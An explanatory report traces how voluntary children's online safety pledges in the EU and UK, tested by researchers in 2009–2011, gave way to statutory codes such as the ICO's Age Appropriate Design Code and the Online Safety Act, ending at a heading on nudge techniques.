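# How voluntary children's online safety codes became binding law, and what carried over

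## What makes a code voluntary, statutory or binding

Children's online safety codes are sets of rules on how websites, apps and games should treat users under 18. They cover, for example, who can see a child's profile, what a recommendation system may show a child, and how a company finds out a user's age. In Europe, the internet industry wrote many of the early codes itself. Macenaite (2016), in *Protecting children's privacy online*, dates the EU's reliance on industry self-regulation to the mid-1990s and gives several reasons for it. The internet crossed borders, and American companies could sign up to a voluntary rule without a dispute over whose courts had jurisdiction. Technology moved faster than legislation. Governments were also wary of regulating content, because such rules can become censorship.

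Legislatures have since taken over much of this work. The UK passed major laws in 2018 and 2023, and the EU, Australia and several American states have passed their own. Some of today's rules closely resemble the old voluntary promises, but a company that ignores the rules now risks a fine.

The two British regulators that matter most here are the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, and Ofcom, which regulates communications. The ICO wrote the Age Appropriate Design Code, or Children's Code, a set of 15 standards for online services that children are likely to use. Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which makes social media, search and pornography services legally responsible for protecting their users. On 30 September 2026, a new body called the Information Commission took over the ICO's functions with the same role and powers, according to DCMS's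 *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

### Degrees of legal force

The word "code" indicates little about legal force. The same rule, such as keeping a child's profile private unless the child changes the setting, can appear in a promise that no court will enforce or in a law backed by heavy fines. The table lists the forms from weakest to strongest.

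| Degree | Example | Who writes it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | The CEO Coalition's Statement of Purpose (2011), in which technology companies promised to work on matters such as parental controls | The companies | The companies |
| Pledge with outside checks | The Safer Social Networking Principles for the EU (2009) | The companies, in consultation with a European Commission task force | Researchers working for the Commission |
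| Statutory code that courts must take into account | The UK's Age Appropriate Design Code (2020) | The ICO, on Parliament's instruction | The ICO and the courts |
| Code that works as a safe harbour | Ofcom's Protection of Children Codes (2025) | Ofcom, subject to Parliament | Ofcom |
| Duty of care | The children's safety duties in the Online Safety Act 2023 | Parliament | Ofcom |
| Outright prohibition | Australia's bar on social media accounts for under-16s (in force since December 2025) | Parliament | The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator |

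The steps overlap in practice. A safe harbour, for instance, depends on an underlying legal duty. Co-regulation is a mixed form in which industry drafts the rules and a regulator can approve, reject or replace them.

### What each step changes for a company

Companies that sign a pledge choose its wording, which tends to be loose. Macenaite compared four European schemes by who wrote the rules, who monitored them and what sanctions existed. The three schemes on child safety consisted of general aims, such as "to take positive action to make the Internet a better place for kids". Two of them, the 2009 principles and the CEO Coalition, had no sanctions, so the Commission could only criticise poor performers in its press releases. Macenaite finds the vagueness unsurprising because protecting children brings companies no direct income, and they join such schemes for other reasons, such as improving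 their public image and hoping to prevent or shape a law. A vague promise serves those purposes at least as well as a precise one, and it is harder to catch a company breaking it.

Loose wording lets very different services sign the same text. It also avoids setting detailed rules too early, which Macenaite thought might be a risk for age verification because few technical solutions existed. She does not treat voluntary codes as inherently weak. The fourth scheme she discusses, a code of the European direct marketing federation FEDMA, contained specific prohibitions, and the EU's data protection authorities had approved it. National marketing associations handled complaints and could expel a member or refer its case to a regulator. Even so, FEDMA did not officially assess how far its members complied. Its code was backed by an existing data protection law and by associations whose membership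 was worth keeping, and the child safety pledges had less of both kinds of support.

Outside checks mean a company is no longer the only judge of its own conduct, but their value depends on what the checker does. In Staksrud and Lobe (2010), *Evaluation of the Implementation of the Safer Social Networking Principles*, national experts opened accounts on 25 services and compared what they found with the companies' declarations. For another European scheme, the ICT Coalition, an independent assessor worked from the companies' own statements and did not test their products. In both cases, it was up to the outsider to find a failing, and the penalty for the company was embarrassment.

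With a statutory code, companies no longer control the text. The *Data Protection Act 2018* required the ICO to write the Age Appropriate Design Code and to consult, among others, children, parents, child development experts and trade associations. It gave either House of Parliament 40 days to reject the code. Under section 127 of the Act, breaking the code does not in itself make a company liable in court, but courts and the ICO must take the code into account wherever it is relevant to a question before them. The solicitor Julian Hayes (2021, *Managing risk*) describes the code as lacking the force of law itself but setting out what companies must do to comply with laws that have it.

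If a game shows a 12-year-old's profile to every other player, the ICO cannot fine the game's maker simply for breaking the code's standard on default settings. It has to find a breach of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU data protection law that the UK kept in its own version after Brexit. The GDPR's accountability principle requires a company to be able to demonstrate its own compliance. According to the ICO's *At a glance*, a company that has departed from the code is "likely to find it more difficult" to do so. In practice, the game's maker ends up having to explain why a public profile was fair to a 12-year-old. The ICO is more willing to give a company time to put things right if it has documented its reason for departing from the code. Conforming to the code gives a company strong evidence that it has met the GDPR, but section 127 does not guarantee that it will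 be treated as having done so.

A safe harbour provides that guarantee. Under section 49 of the Online Safety Act, a company that takes the measures Ofcom recommends for a duty counts as complying with that duty. For example, Ofcom recommends that large search engines filter pornography and content promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of the results of users they have determined to be children, who should not be able to switch the filter off. A search company may protect children in another way, but it must then keep a record of its reasoning and be able to show that its method satisfies the Act, as Ofcom's *Protecting children from harms online* (2025) explains. Following the code is therefore the cautious choice for a legal department. But a company that has taken every recommended measure has little legal reason to do more, and whatever Ofcom leaves out may go undone.

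A duty of care requires each company to assess the risks that its own service poses to children of different ages and take proportionate steps against them, whether or not a rule covers the feature in question. The Online Safety Act names certain kinds of harmful content, such as bullying and dangerous stunts, and adds an open category for anything else that presents "a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children". A company therefore cannot defend itself by saying that no regulator had thought of the problem. But deciding what is "proportionate" takes judgement, and a company may learn that it judged wrongly only when it is investigated. This uncertainty is a large part of why companies find a safe harbour attractive.

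A prohibition leaves less to dispute. Australia's law requires platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts, but does not hold them liable for every child who gets through. Because a safer design earns no exemption, disputes are about a user's age and how hard the company tried to determine it.

Penalties for a breach also rise, though unevenly. For serious breaches of data protection law, the ICO can impose a fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and it can also issue warnings, reprimands and enforcement notices. Under the Online Safety Act the maximum is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, as ITV News reported in *Ofcom announces 'game changing' new rules to keep children safe online* (2025). For a company with £10 billion in revenue, the maximum fines would be £400 million and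 £1 billion. The percentage exceeds the fixed sum above about £440 million of turnover under data protection law and £180 million of revenue under the Online Safety Act. Below those thresholds the fixed sums apply, and either could ruin a small firm. Senior managers may also face criminal liability in some situations, for example if they fail to ensure that their company answers Ofcom's requests for information, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *UK Online Safety Act 2023*. The deterrent effect also depends on how likely a regulator is to investigate, and a company may be influenced less by a high maximum that no regulator comes near than by a modest fine it expects to pay.

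### Defaults, tools and age checks

Voluntary, statutory and binding codes draw on the same few kinds of protection. One is protection by default, which is on from the start without a child or parent having to do anything. In 2021, for example, YouTube made videos uploaded by under-18s private by default. In *Default settings*, the ICO insists on such protections because many children never change the settings they are given, so offering a private option is not enough. A child may still switch to a less private setting, but the company should not nudge the child towards it, and optional uses of the child's data stay off until the child turns each one on.

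An end-user tool is a protection that a child or parent has to find and switch on. Parental controls are the usual example, and they can be hard to find. Staksrud and Lobe's testers looked for them on the seven services whose owners said they promoted such controls, and found them easily on three, with difficulty on two and not at all on the other two. A less patient parent would presumably have done worse. Families can fit these tools to a particular child, but a company can truthfully say that it offers a tool which hardly anyone uses.

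Age assurance means estimating or verifying a user's age. The cheapest method is asking the user to type a birth date. Other methods include estimates by artificial intelligence, checks by an outside firm, and official photo identification. All the services in the 2010 tests asked for a birth date. Where a site turned away an 11-year-old, the tester tried again with the same profile and claimed to be 15. That worked immediately on seven services, and on two more after the tester deleted a cookie, a small file that lets a site recognise a returning browser. Twelve services blocked the second attempt. Every tester later got in on the same computer by creating a new profile with an older age.

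Ofcom now expects much more of the riskiest services. Those that allow pornography have had to use "highly effective" age assurance since 25 July 2025, a deadline Melanie Dawes gave as Ofcom's chief executive in her *Letter from Dame Melanie Dawes on Ofcom's protection of children statement*. Hayes points out that stronger checks collect sensitive data about adults and children and create new targets for hackers.

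Special default settings for children depend on age checks, because the service has to know which users are children. A service can avoid this by giving everyone the protective setting, as some social networks already did with private profiles in 2009. Hayes expected small firms that feared making a mistake to similarly make their whole service suitable for children.

### How rules carry over

A rule carries over when it reappears in a later set of rules, either with legal force or in another country or field.

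Voluntary commitments can later become legal requirements. The 2009 principles recommended private profiles by default for under-18s, and in 2020 a similar requirement appeared in the ICO's statutory code. The similarity doesn't prove that the ICO took the requirement from the principles, because Article 25 of the GDPR already required companies to ensure that personal data would not, by default, be open to an indefinite number of people, and the ICO cites that article as a basis for its standard. Protection for children has also moved from the code into legislation. Since February 2026, the UK's version of Article 25 has required services that children are likely to use to take account of children's need for higher protection, which is one of the changes behind the updated guidance in *Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online*.

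A rule can also spread from one country to another. The ICO says in *Background to the Children's Code* that California and Ireland have emulated the British approach. This is the ICO's account of its own success, and Ireland's regulator was already consulting on its own principles in 2021, so Ireland may have developed its approach partly independently. Companies can also apply a rule abroad where no foreign law requires it. Hayes noted in 2021 that some of the largest platforms had applied their new protections for children worldwide.

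The remaining route runs from children's safety to artificial intelligence. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as giving substantial help with biological weapons, and to publish safety frameworks that explain what they test for and how they will respond if they find it. Sixteen companies made promises of this kind at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each developer writes its own framework and in large part judges its own compliance, which puts these commitments close to the social networks' position in 2009, and legislators in California and the EU have begun to turn parts of them into law. The record on children's safety is a useful comparison because it is longer. Outsiders tested the promises, legislatures replaced many of them, and regulators have had time to impose fines.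 The comparison is limited, however, because a researcher could check a social network's promise by opening an account as an 11-year-old, whereas checking a developer's claims about an unreleased model requires the developer's cooperation. Harm to children online is also common enough to count, while the worst harms that AI frameworks address need to be prevented before they happen even once.

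## Voluntary codes and the tests they were put to, 1996 to 2011

Britain's first lasting scheme dealt with images of child abuse, and only indirectly with children who were online. In 1996 the Metropolitan Police warned internet service providers that they could be prosecuted over illegal images in the newsgroups (public discussion boards) they carried. The industry responded by founding the Internet Watch Foundation, a hotline that takes reports from the public, assesses the material and tells providers what to take down. Providers joined voluntarily, but they had a strong reason to cooperate because the images were already illegal and a provider that ignored a notice could hardly claim ignorance.

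Other countries set up similar hotlines, and in 1999 an international association, INHOPE, began to link them with support from an EU programme. By 2011 every EU member state had a hotline, according to the European Commission's *Protecting Children in the Digital World* (2011), and 19 had procedures for getting providers to remove illegal content.

### Guidance for services that were legal but risky

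Chat rooms and social networks were a harder case, because a company broke no law by letting strangers see a 13-year-old's profile. In March 2001 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, set up a Task Force on Child Protection on the Internet. The UK Council for Child Internet Safety (UKCCIS) lists the guides the task force produced: one on chat and instant messaging in 2003, one each on moderation and search engines in 2005, and one on social networking in 2008.

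The council came out of the Byron Review. Gordon Brown, then prime minister, had asked the clinical psychologist Tanya Byron to study the risks that the internet and video games posed to children. In March 2008 she recommended a national council, and she preferred voluntary codes of practice to new legislation where codes would be enough. The following month ministers launched the social networking guide, the Home Office's *Good practice guidance for the providers of social networking* (2008), which opened with a foreword by the Home Secretary and statements of support. The Home Office's *Closing the net on sex offenders* (2008) paired the guide with a plan for police to pass the email addresses of registered child sex offenders to the networks.

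The 2010 edition of the UK government's *Good practice guidance for the providers of social networking* names the people who worked on it. Annie Mullins of Vodafone chaired the project team, which included staff from Facebook, MySpace, Bebo, Google, Yahoo! and the children's charities NSPCC and Childnet. Another contributor came from the ICO, which later wrote the Children's Code.

Clause 4.9 of that edition contains the private-by-default rule. Providers should set the full profile of anyone registering under 18 to "private" or to the user's approved contacts. Only friends could then view the profile or contact the child, unless the child changed the setting. The drafters saw less need for this on services where trained moderators checked content before it appeared and profiles held very little personal information. They also left companies to judge "where and how far to apply any specific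 point".

The guide asked for less on age checks because companies could check an adult's age against the electoral register or credit agency data, but few comparable sources existed for children. Although the guide was otherwise optional, it also made a legal argument for treating children differently. The Data Protection Act 1998 made no distinction between children and adults, but it required companies to handle personal information fairly, and an explanation that was fair to an adult might not be fair to a child.

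American officials bargained with companies directly. The attorneys general of 49 states and the District of Columbia reached an agreement with MySpace in January 2008 and with Facebook that May, covering matters such as privacy settings for teenagers and work on age verification. The agreements were not statutes, but attorneys general can sue companies under consumer protection law, which gave them a leverage that the Home Office task force lacked. (A federal privacy law of 1998 already restricted the collection of data from under-13s without a parent's consent, which is why so many services set their minimum age at 13.)

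The European Commission brokered a framework on safer mobile phone use by children in February 2007, which companies carried out through national codes. By 2011, internet providers in 18 member states also had codes of conduct. Only six states told the Commission that they had a system for checking whether those codes worked, and a minority of 11 thought this kind of self-regulation suited the new ways of going online.

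### The seven principles of 2009

The most detailed voluntary code for social networks came out of a task force of 18 networks, researchers and child welfare organisations that the European Commission convened in 2008. The Commission also consulted the public that year, and its summary covers 54 responses on social networking (European Commission, 2024). The companies then wrote the Safer Social Networking Principles for the EU in consultation with the task force, and 18 of them signed on 10 February 2009, Safer Internet Day. The signatories included Facebook, MySpace, Bebo, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo!, as well as national sites such as Hyves in the Netherlands and Nasza-klasa in Poland. Rate in Estonia and Tuenti in Spain joined in June.

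The signatories agreed to seven principles:

1. Give children, parents and teachers clear safety information and rules of conduct.
2. Work towards services that suit the age of their intended audience, for example by refusing or deleting users below the minimum age.
3. Give users tools to manage unwanted contact and content, such as private profiles, blocking and control over comments.
4. Provide an easy way to report breaches of the rules, acknowledge reports and act on them quickly.
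5. Remove illegal content after a notification, and share reports of it with the police or hotlines.
6. Offer privacy settings that are easy to find, with enough information for users to choose sensibly.
7. Assess the service for risks to children and decide how to review reported material.

The EU text included private profiles by default under its third principle, in nearly the same words as the British clause 4.9, including the remark that some providers make every user's profile private. But the rule was one item in a list of measures introduced with "may include for example", and each company was to assess for itself which measures suited its service. A network could therefore sign in good faith while leaving teenagers' profiles open.

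Companies had practical reasons to like this arrangement. Luc Delany, a European policy associate at Google, argued in the week of the signing that industry could react faster than legislators. He also said that Google was not really a social networking service, although parts of YouTube had social features, and that it would "endeavor to uphold the principles".

The principles differed from most earlier codes in how they were followed up. Each company had to publish a self-declaration describing how its services met each principle, and the Commission committed to monitoring the results within a year. Nineteen companies submitted declarations between April and June 2009, but the Italian site Giovani did not.

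### The first evaluation

Staksrud and Lobe led the evaluation, in which 13 national experts tested the main language versions of 25 services in October and November 2009. They first checked whether a company's declaration matched the principles it had signed, and then whether its service matched the declaration. For each principle a service received two points for compliance, one for partial compliance and none for failure.

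The companies' declarations scored well, with eight services graded excellent, eight good, five fair and one poor. When testers checked the services themselves, two were graded excellent, ten good and ten fair. The 25 services received 22 grades because Giovani had no declaration to compare and the evaluators merged two pairs of sister sites. The tests covered only five principles, because testing the other two, on illegal and prohibited material, would have raised ethical and practical problems. "Good" meant eight or nine points out of ten, so a service could earn it while falling short on two of the five.

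These grades measured whether companies kept their commitments, not whether children were safe. The operator of the Danish site Arto wrote in its declaration, "we do not set profiles as private", because teenagers were the intended audience. The Danish tester could search for and contact users of any age. The site-by-site volume that Staksrud and Lobe edited still counts Arto as compliant with the third principle in both comparisons, because the text allowed it to decline the most protective option and the service worked as described.

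The operators of 14 services claimed that profiles of under-18s were private by default. Testers found this setting on seven of them. On five others, other users could see some of the child's personal information, and on two the tester found no specific restriction. Testers also found the setting on six services whose operators had never mentioned it, so 13 of the 25 services had it. Search features could undo some of that protection. Using an adult account, testers found profiles of children aged 12 or under on eight services.

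The age limits were easy to get round. On several sites, testers only had to change the birth date. They also got into seven of the 20 services that required email verification without completing that step.

The test of reporting tools produced the starkest result. The testers, posing in most cases as an 11-year-old, wrote to each service that "someone is sending me scary messages" and asked what to do. Of 22 services, seven replied within 24 hours, two replied within three or four days, and thirteen sent no reply during the testing period. An automatic acknowledgement did not count as a reply, which seems fair, since a frightened child needs advice more than confirmation that the message arrived. The testers did not say who was sending the messages or mention anything specific to the service, so some companies may not have recognised the request as a report they could act on. Staksrud and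 Lobe still thought that a child asking for help should get some answer.

They also found protections that companies had not reported. Seven of the 12 services whose declarations did not mention safety material for parents and teachers provided it anyway, and six services acknowledged users' reports without having claimed to. The declaration form used open questions, and some operators probably left things out. The self-declarations were therefore unreliable both when they claimed a protection and when they omitted one.

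The evaluation had limits, which its leaders acknowledged. Adults did the testing, the services varied widely, and several months separated the declarations from the tests. Companies also had input, as the task force commented on the draft questionnaire and each network could comment on its own report before publication. Viviane Reding, the commissioner responsible, still concluded that minors' profiles "need to be set to private by default" and that abuse reports needed quick answers, according to the legal news service Out-Law.

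### The second assessment

The Commission ordered another round, coordinated by Verónica Donoso of the University of Antwerp. Testers covered 14 networks in December 2010 and January 2011 and published the results that June. Some things had clearly improved. According to the European Commission's *Digital Agenda* (2011), ten of the 14 now answered a request for help, up from five of 14 a year earlier, and most replied in less than a day. Twelve kept minors' profiles out of external search engines, up from six in 2010.

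But only Bebo and MySpace limited a minor's profile to approved contacts by default. On ten of the 14 services, friends of friends or strangers could contact a minor through messages or public comments. Neelie Kroes, who had taken over the portfolio from Reding, said she was disappointed and would urge companies to make a clear commitment in a revised agreement.

Nine more services were tested between March and June 2011, including a blogging platform, virtual worlds, photo and video sites and the gaming network Xbox Live (MediaLaws, 2011). The results, which the European Commission (2011) announced in September, were similar to those of the first phase. Seven services answered requests for help, but only Habbo Hotel and Xbox Live had private profiles by default. Across both phases, 17 of 23 services answered requests for help and four made children's profiles private by default.

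Those four passes seem inconsistent with the results a year earlier, when 13 services passed. Staksrud and Lobe had also listed ten services as good examples of showing personal information only to friends. The second assessment retested nine of them, and seven, including Facebook, failed the test of default privacy. Some companies may have loosened their settings between the two assessments. The second test may also have been stricter, since in 2011 the Commission counted friends of friends as potential strangers. Either way, the 2009 text did not define "private" precisely enough to establish what a company had promised.

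Arto's second report shows problems that a label can hide. The operator stated in its declaration that profiles displayed only a user's name, age and area. Donoso (2011) reports in *Results of the Assessment of the Implementation of the Safer Social Networking* that anyone, registered or not, could also see a minor's school, photographs, political views and list of contacts. Choosing the "private" setting did not hide these details from other registered users. The tester also staged a bullying incident with invented accounts. Arto's support staff answered within an hour and a half, which counts as a success on response time, and closed one bully's account. They took no action against the second bully, and the first could register again with the same email address.

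### How much the pledges were worth

The principles did give companies, charities and officials a common set of terms. When industry drafted its next set of principles, Childnet (2014) proposed additions taken largely from the British guidance and the 2009 text, and described both as good practice that industry had already agreed. A company cannot easily call a rule unworkable when it has signed a document recommending that rule and some of its competitors already follow it.

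Some of the promises were also specific enough for outsiders to test. A tester with two accounts could check in an afternoon whether a company answered reports and kept profiles private by default. Replies doubled in the second round, which suggests that testing worked where a company could fix the problem by staffing a help desk. The companies knew roughly what would be tested, because the first report included the questionnaire, but a child who wrote for help in 2011 was still more likely to get an answer than before. Making profiles private by default was a bigger concession for businesses that depended on people finding one another, and two rounds of public criticism achieved little there.

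The Commission had no sanctions to use, so it depended on publicity. The digital rights group EDRi reported the results in *Low level of protection for minor's privacy on social networks* (2011), and other outlets also covered them. Macenaite notes that the principles lacked even a procedure for handling complaints. She also doubts whether the evaluations were fully independent, since the Commission had promoted the scheme and then approved and published the reports on it. That concern matters less because the reports were unflattering.

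Livingstone (2014), in *Risky social networking practices*, explains that co-regulation, unlike self-regulation, requires a legal connection between the industry's system and state regulation, and requires the state to use its own resources to make sure that public goals are met. The Commission facilitated the principles and paid for the tests, but it had no legal power over the signatories. Without such power, Livingstone argues, independent evaluation becomes especially important.

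The codes' coverage was also limited. Companies that never signed were not tested, and only ten member states reported any guidelines on social networking, which led to the verdict, in a European Parliament summary, that soft law suffered from "rather patchy implementation". Out-Law reported that in a survey of 25,000 young people, 38% of those aged 9 to 12 had a social network profile, although most networks barred under-13s. In the same research, only 56% of 11- and 12-year-olds said they knew how to change their privacy settings, so the rest were in effect left with the defaults.

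### The CEO Coalition

In December 2011, Kroes's revised agreement took the form of the CEO Coalition, formally the Coalition to Make a Better and Safer Internet for Children. About 31 companies joined, including phone makers, broadcasters and internet providers as well as social networks. They agreed to work on reporting tools, age-appropriate privacy settings, content classification, parental controls and the removal of child abuse material.

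With its wider membership, the coalition made a weaker commitment on privacy settings. As Macenaite describes it, the companies undertook only to pool their current practices and information about a possible single standard, whereas the 2009 signatories had put private profiles for under-18s in writing as a recommended default. There was also no outside testing. The coalition reviewed its own first year and judged that it had made progress everywhere but needed to do more, and individual companies published separate reports in January 2014.

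The CEO Coalition also duplicated existing work. A group of companies had spent the previous year drafting the ICT Coalition's principles without the Commission, and adopted them in January 2012. The two coalitions had overlapping members and much the same aims, and Macenaite could not see why the Commission had started a parallel effort. By the time she wrote, in 2016, the CEO Coalition was largely inactive, and she expected any further cooperation to go little beyond raising awareness and sharing educational material.

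## How the UK Age Appropriate Design Code became law, 2012 to 2021

The British campaign for a binding code started with a charter. Beeban Kidron, a film director, joined the House of Lords in 2012 and a year later released *InRealLife*, a documentary about teenagers and the internet. In 2015 she launched iRights, later renamed 5Rights, a framework of five rights for everyone under 18:

1. The right to remove: to edit or delete what they have posted.
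2. The right to know: to find out who holds their information and what they do with it.
3. The right to safety and support: to get help with illegal or distressing experiences.
4. The right to informed and conscious use: to explore freely and to stop when they choose.
5. The right to digital literacy: to learn how digital technology works and how to question it.

Organisations could endorse the 5Rights framework, but it had no more legal force than the seven European principles of 2009. It set out rights that children could claim, whereas the European principles listed measures that companies might take. It also covered design that keeps children online longer than they intend, which the European principles did not.

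### A clause in the Data Protection Bill

Kidron's opportunity came in 2017, when the government introduced a bill to supplement the GDPR in British law. The GDPR let each country set the age, between 13 and 16, at which children could consent to the use of their data, and the UK chose 13. An introductory passage of the GDPR states that children "merit specific protection", but the bill had no rules on what a service owed a 13-year-old who had consented.

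Kidron gathered support from several parties for an amendment requiring the ICO to write design standards. The government backed it after long debate in both Houses, and Margot James, the minister for data protection, became a vocal supporter. Elizabeth Denham, then Information Commissioner, and her deputy Steve Wood described the process in an article for the IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists.

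The result was a compromise in which campaigners got a statutory code with a broad scope and a deadline, and ministers avoided creating a new offence or regulator. Lord Ashton of Hyde, a junior minister, told the Lords in December 2017 that the code would work through existing data protection enforcement. He added that "any organisation that ignores it is taking a significant legal risk", which the ICO's *Consultation on Age appropriate design* (2020) quotes in reply to critics. The government also promised a list of topics for the ICO to take into account, including default privacy settings, geolocation, profiling and techniques to keep users engaged, but the list never became part of the Act. The content of the code remained the ICO's responsibility, according to the *Explanatory memorandum to the Age Appropriate Design Code 2020*, which DCMS, then the department responsible for digital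 policy, laid before Parliament.

Section 123 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* covered online services "likely to be accessed by children". Parliament chose this phrase over narrower ones because child protection laws elsewhere had covered only services designed for children, and missed others that children used. The section required the ICO to consider children's different needs at different ages and the UK's obligations under the 1989 UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. It excluded counselling and preventive services, such as health screening, so that the code would not restrict children seeking help.

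The Act lets the Commissioner decide which standards are "desirable" in light of children's best interests. This broad wording allowed the ICO to recommend designs that data protection law might not strictly require, although the ICO could penalise only breaches of that law. Much of the dispute over the draft concerned this difference.

### The draft and the objections

The ICO called for views between June and December 2018 and received 97 responses. It also commissioned the research company Revealing Reality to talk to children and parents. Some children described the way companies used their data as "nosy", "rude" and a "bit freaky". In April 2019 the ICO published a draft with 16 standards, *Age appropriate design* (2019), and gave the public just over six weeks to comment. techUK, a trade association for technology companies, called that period "extremely tight" for such complex issues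 in *techUK response to the ICO’s draft Age Appropriate Design Code* (Bradley, 2019).

The ICO received more than 450 responses and held 57 roundtable meetings while developing and introducing the code. Most respondents supported its aims. Children's organisations wanted the ICO to bring in the whole draft quickly. The Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights, welcomed stronger default privacy settings in its *Comments on the ICO draft Age Appropriate Design Code of Practice* (2019). Online services and their trade associations argued that the draft treated very different services alike, went beyond data protection and would cost so much that some companies might leave the UK.

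The ICO denied that it had exceeded its remit but changed the text. It promised to judge companies against the headline standards and to treat the detailed guidance beneath them as help for those who needed it. It removed governance from the list, leaving 15 standards, and limited risk assessments to risks from the use of children's data. After companies complained about the planned three-month transition, the ICO extended it to 12 months, the longest that section 123 allowed. ISBA's *ICO publish age appropriate design code* attributes several changes to objections from techUK and from ISBA itself, which represents British advertisers.

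Some of the complaints about cost were objections to existing law. Companies warned that switching off targeted advertising by default would lose them revenue. The ICO answered that advertising based on a person's online behaviour already needed consent under the GDPR and the Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations (PECR), which cover cookies and electronic marketing. This was a good answer on advertising, but it didn't address the cost of rebuilding an app. In January 2020 the ICO reported that the government saw no need for an economic impact assessment because the code only explained existing requirements. By June the Secretary of State had asked for one anyway, along with a review a year after the code came into force.

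### The final standards

The ICO submitted the final text on 22 November 2019, at the end of the 18 months the Act allowed. The government then notified the European Commission and had to wait until 23 April 2020 for comments, but received none. Ministers laid the code before Parliament in June, and it came into force on 2 September 2020. The table groups the code's standards by purpose, using the numbering in the ICO's *Age appropriate design*.

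| Purpose | Standards |
|---|---|
| Working out what a service owes children | Best interests of the child (1), data protection impact assessments (2), age appropriate application (3) |
| Limiting the use of data from the start | Default settings (7), data minimisation (8), data sharing (9), geolocation (10), profiling (12) |
| Restricting harmful or manipulative design | Detrimental use of data (5), nudge techniques (13) |
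| Informing children and keeping promises to them | Transparency (4), policies and community standards (6), parental controls (11), online tools (15) |
| Covering physical products | Connected toys and devices (14) |

A company has to implement every standard that is relevant to its service. A news site with no location features can ignore the geolocation standard, but a social network cannot make up for public profiles by writing a clear privacy notice.

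### Which services the code covers

The draft put a heavy burden on companies whose services were meant for adults, because they needed documented evidence that children were unlikely to use them. A service with a significant number of child users fell under the code even if children were a small share of its users. Respondents pointed out that almost every website has some child visitors, and several asked the ICO to limit the code to services directed at children.

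The ICO replied that it could not change the scope Parliament had set. It softened the test by interpreting "likely" as "more probable than not", and it asked companies to consider how much their content appeals to children and how well they keep children out. A service that is unsuitable for children should focus on keeping them out, and if it does, the code does not apply.

This definition only partly answers the complaint of vagueness. At least one child will almost certainly visit a service with millions of users, so the probability means little without a minimum number of children. The code mentions "a substantive and identifiable user group" but gives no figure. A fixed percentage would have been easier to apply, though it would have rewarded companies for not finding out how many of their users were children. Hayes thought advice to use "common sense" would be little comfort to small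 firms, and the ICO later published separate guidance on what the phrase means.

Some respondents also found it confusing that the code treats everyone under 18 as a child, when the GDPR lets children consent to the use of their data at a younger age. The ICO answered that being old enough to consent to data use does not make someone an adult, and that James had told Parliament the code would protect under-18s.

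### Age checks and their cost to privacy

The draft required companies to apply the code to every user unless they had "robust" age verification, and a typed birth date did not count. Critics objected that this would push companies to collect more personal data than they needed, which seemed to contradict the GDPR's rule that companies should collect as little as possible.

The ICO's final standard ties the strength of an age check to the risk. A company can establish age "with a level of certainty that is appropriate to the risks", or it can apply the standards to all its users. If it is unsure of their ages, it can also reduce the risks by using less data. Self-declaration may be enough for low-risk services, and an adult account holder can confirm the ages of other users on the account. A specialist firm can also check a user's age and pass on only a "yes" or "no". The ICO advises against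 making passports or similar documents the only option unless the risk really warrants it, partly because some children have none.

The ICO is right that age checks do not legally contradict data minimisation. A company may collect only the data it needs for a legitimate purpose and may not reuse it, for example to send birthday offers. But lawfully collected data can still leak. The final standard reduces that risk mainly by asking for fewer strong checks than the draft did, which makes it easier for children to lie about their age.

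The ICO recommends that services stop users from entering a new age straight after being refused. This addresses a weakness that Staksrud and Lobe's testers found in 2009, when a rejected 11-year-old could often return immediately and claim to be 15.

### Best interests and impact assessments

The phrase "best interests of the child" comes from Article 3 of the UN convention. Under the code, these interests must be "a primary consideration" in design. A company can still pursue profit, but the ICO considers it unlikely that commercial interests will outweigh a child's right to privacy. A company may also have to weigh one child's interests against another's. Children also have interests in play, friendship, information and forming their own views. A company that shuts teenagers out of a harmless service to save money on compliance would protect their data but neglect these other interests.

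Companies apply this principle through a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a structured review that the GDPR requires before any high-risk use of personal data. The ICO considers a DPIA necessary for every online service that children are likely to use. The company describes what data it will use and why, consults children or parents where appropriate, and explains why the use is necessary and proportionate. It then identifies the risks, chooses measures to address them, and records the result before launch.

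The risks include grooming, bullying, compulsive use and lost sleep. The company must consider how likely and how serious each harm is, so an unlikely but grave harm can still count as a high risk. If it cannot reduce a high risk, it must consult the ICO before going ahead. Some respondents said topics such as self-esteem had nothing to do with data protection. The ICO kept them on the list but asked companies to consider them only where the use of data contributes to the harm. This would include a recommendation system that uses a girl's viewing history to select dieting videos.

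### High privacy by default

The default settings standard is the strongest version of the private-profile rule up to that point. Other users can see a child's personal data only if the child changes the settings to allow it. The standard also covers the company's own optional uses of the data and access by other firms, neither of which the 2009 rule had addressed. If a child tries to weaken a setting, the company should explain the consequences in terms that suit the child's age. It should usually let the child choose whether the change is permanent or lasts only for the current session. Software updates must not undo a child's choices.

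A company can depart from the default in two ways. It does not have to offer a privacy setting for data its basic service needs to work, such as a user's location in a map app. The ICO added this clarification after the consultation and warned that it would examine such claims "very carefully". A company can also choose a different default if it demonstrates a compelling reason that takes account of the child's best interests.

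Two related standards limit what data companies collect from children and share with others. Companies should let children choose each optional feature separately, so that using a music app's search does not also sign them up for recommendations. They need a compelling reason to share children's data, such as preventing abuse. Selling the data for commercial reuse is unlikely to qualify.

Geolocation options must start switched off, and the child should see an obvious sign whenever tracking is active. An option that shows a child's location to other people must return to "off" after each session, because sharing it can put the child in physical danger. Some respondents wanted to ban children from using these options entirely, but the ICO thought that went too far.

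Profiling is the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. Options that depend on it must be off by default, unless there is a compelling reason such as recognising that a disabled child needs subtitles. If a child turns profiling on, the company must protect the child from its effects, for instance by labelling content and having people review some of it. The ICO reasons that a company has more responsibility for a video it chose for a child than for one the child searched for. A company that cannot provide suitable safeguards should not let children turn on personalised recommendations.

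### Nudges and features that prolong use

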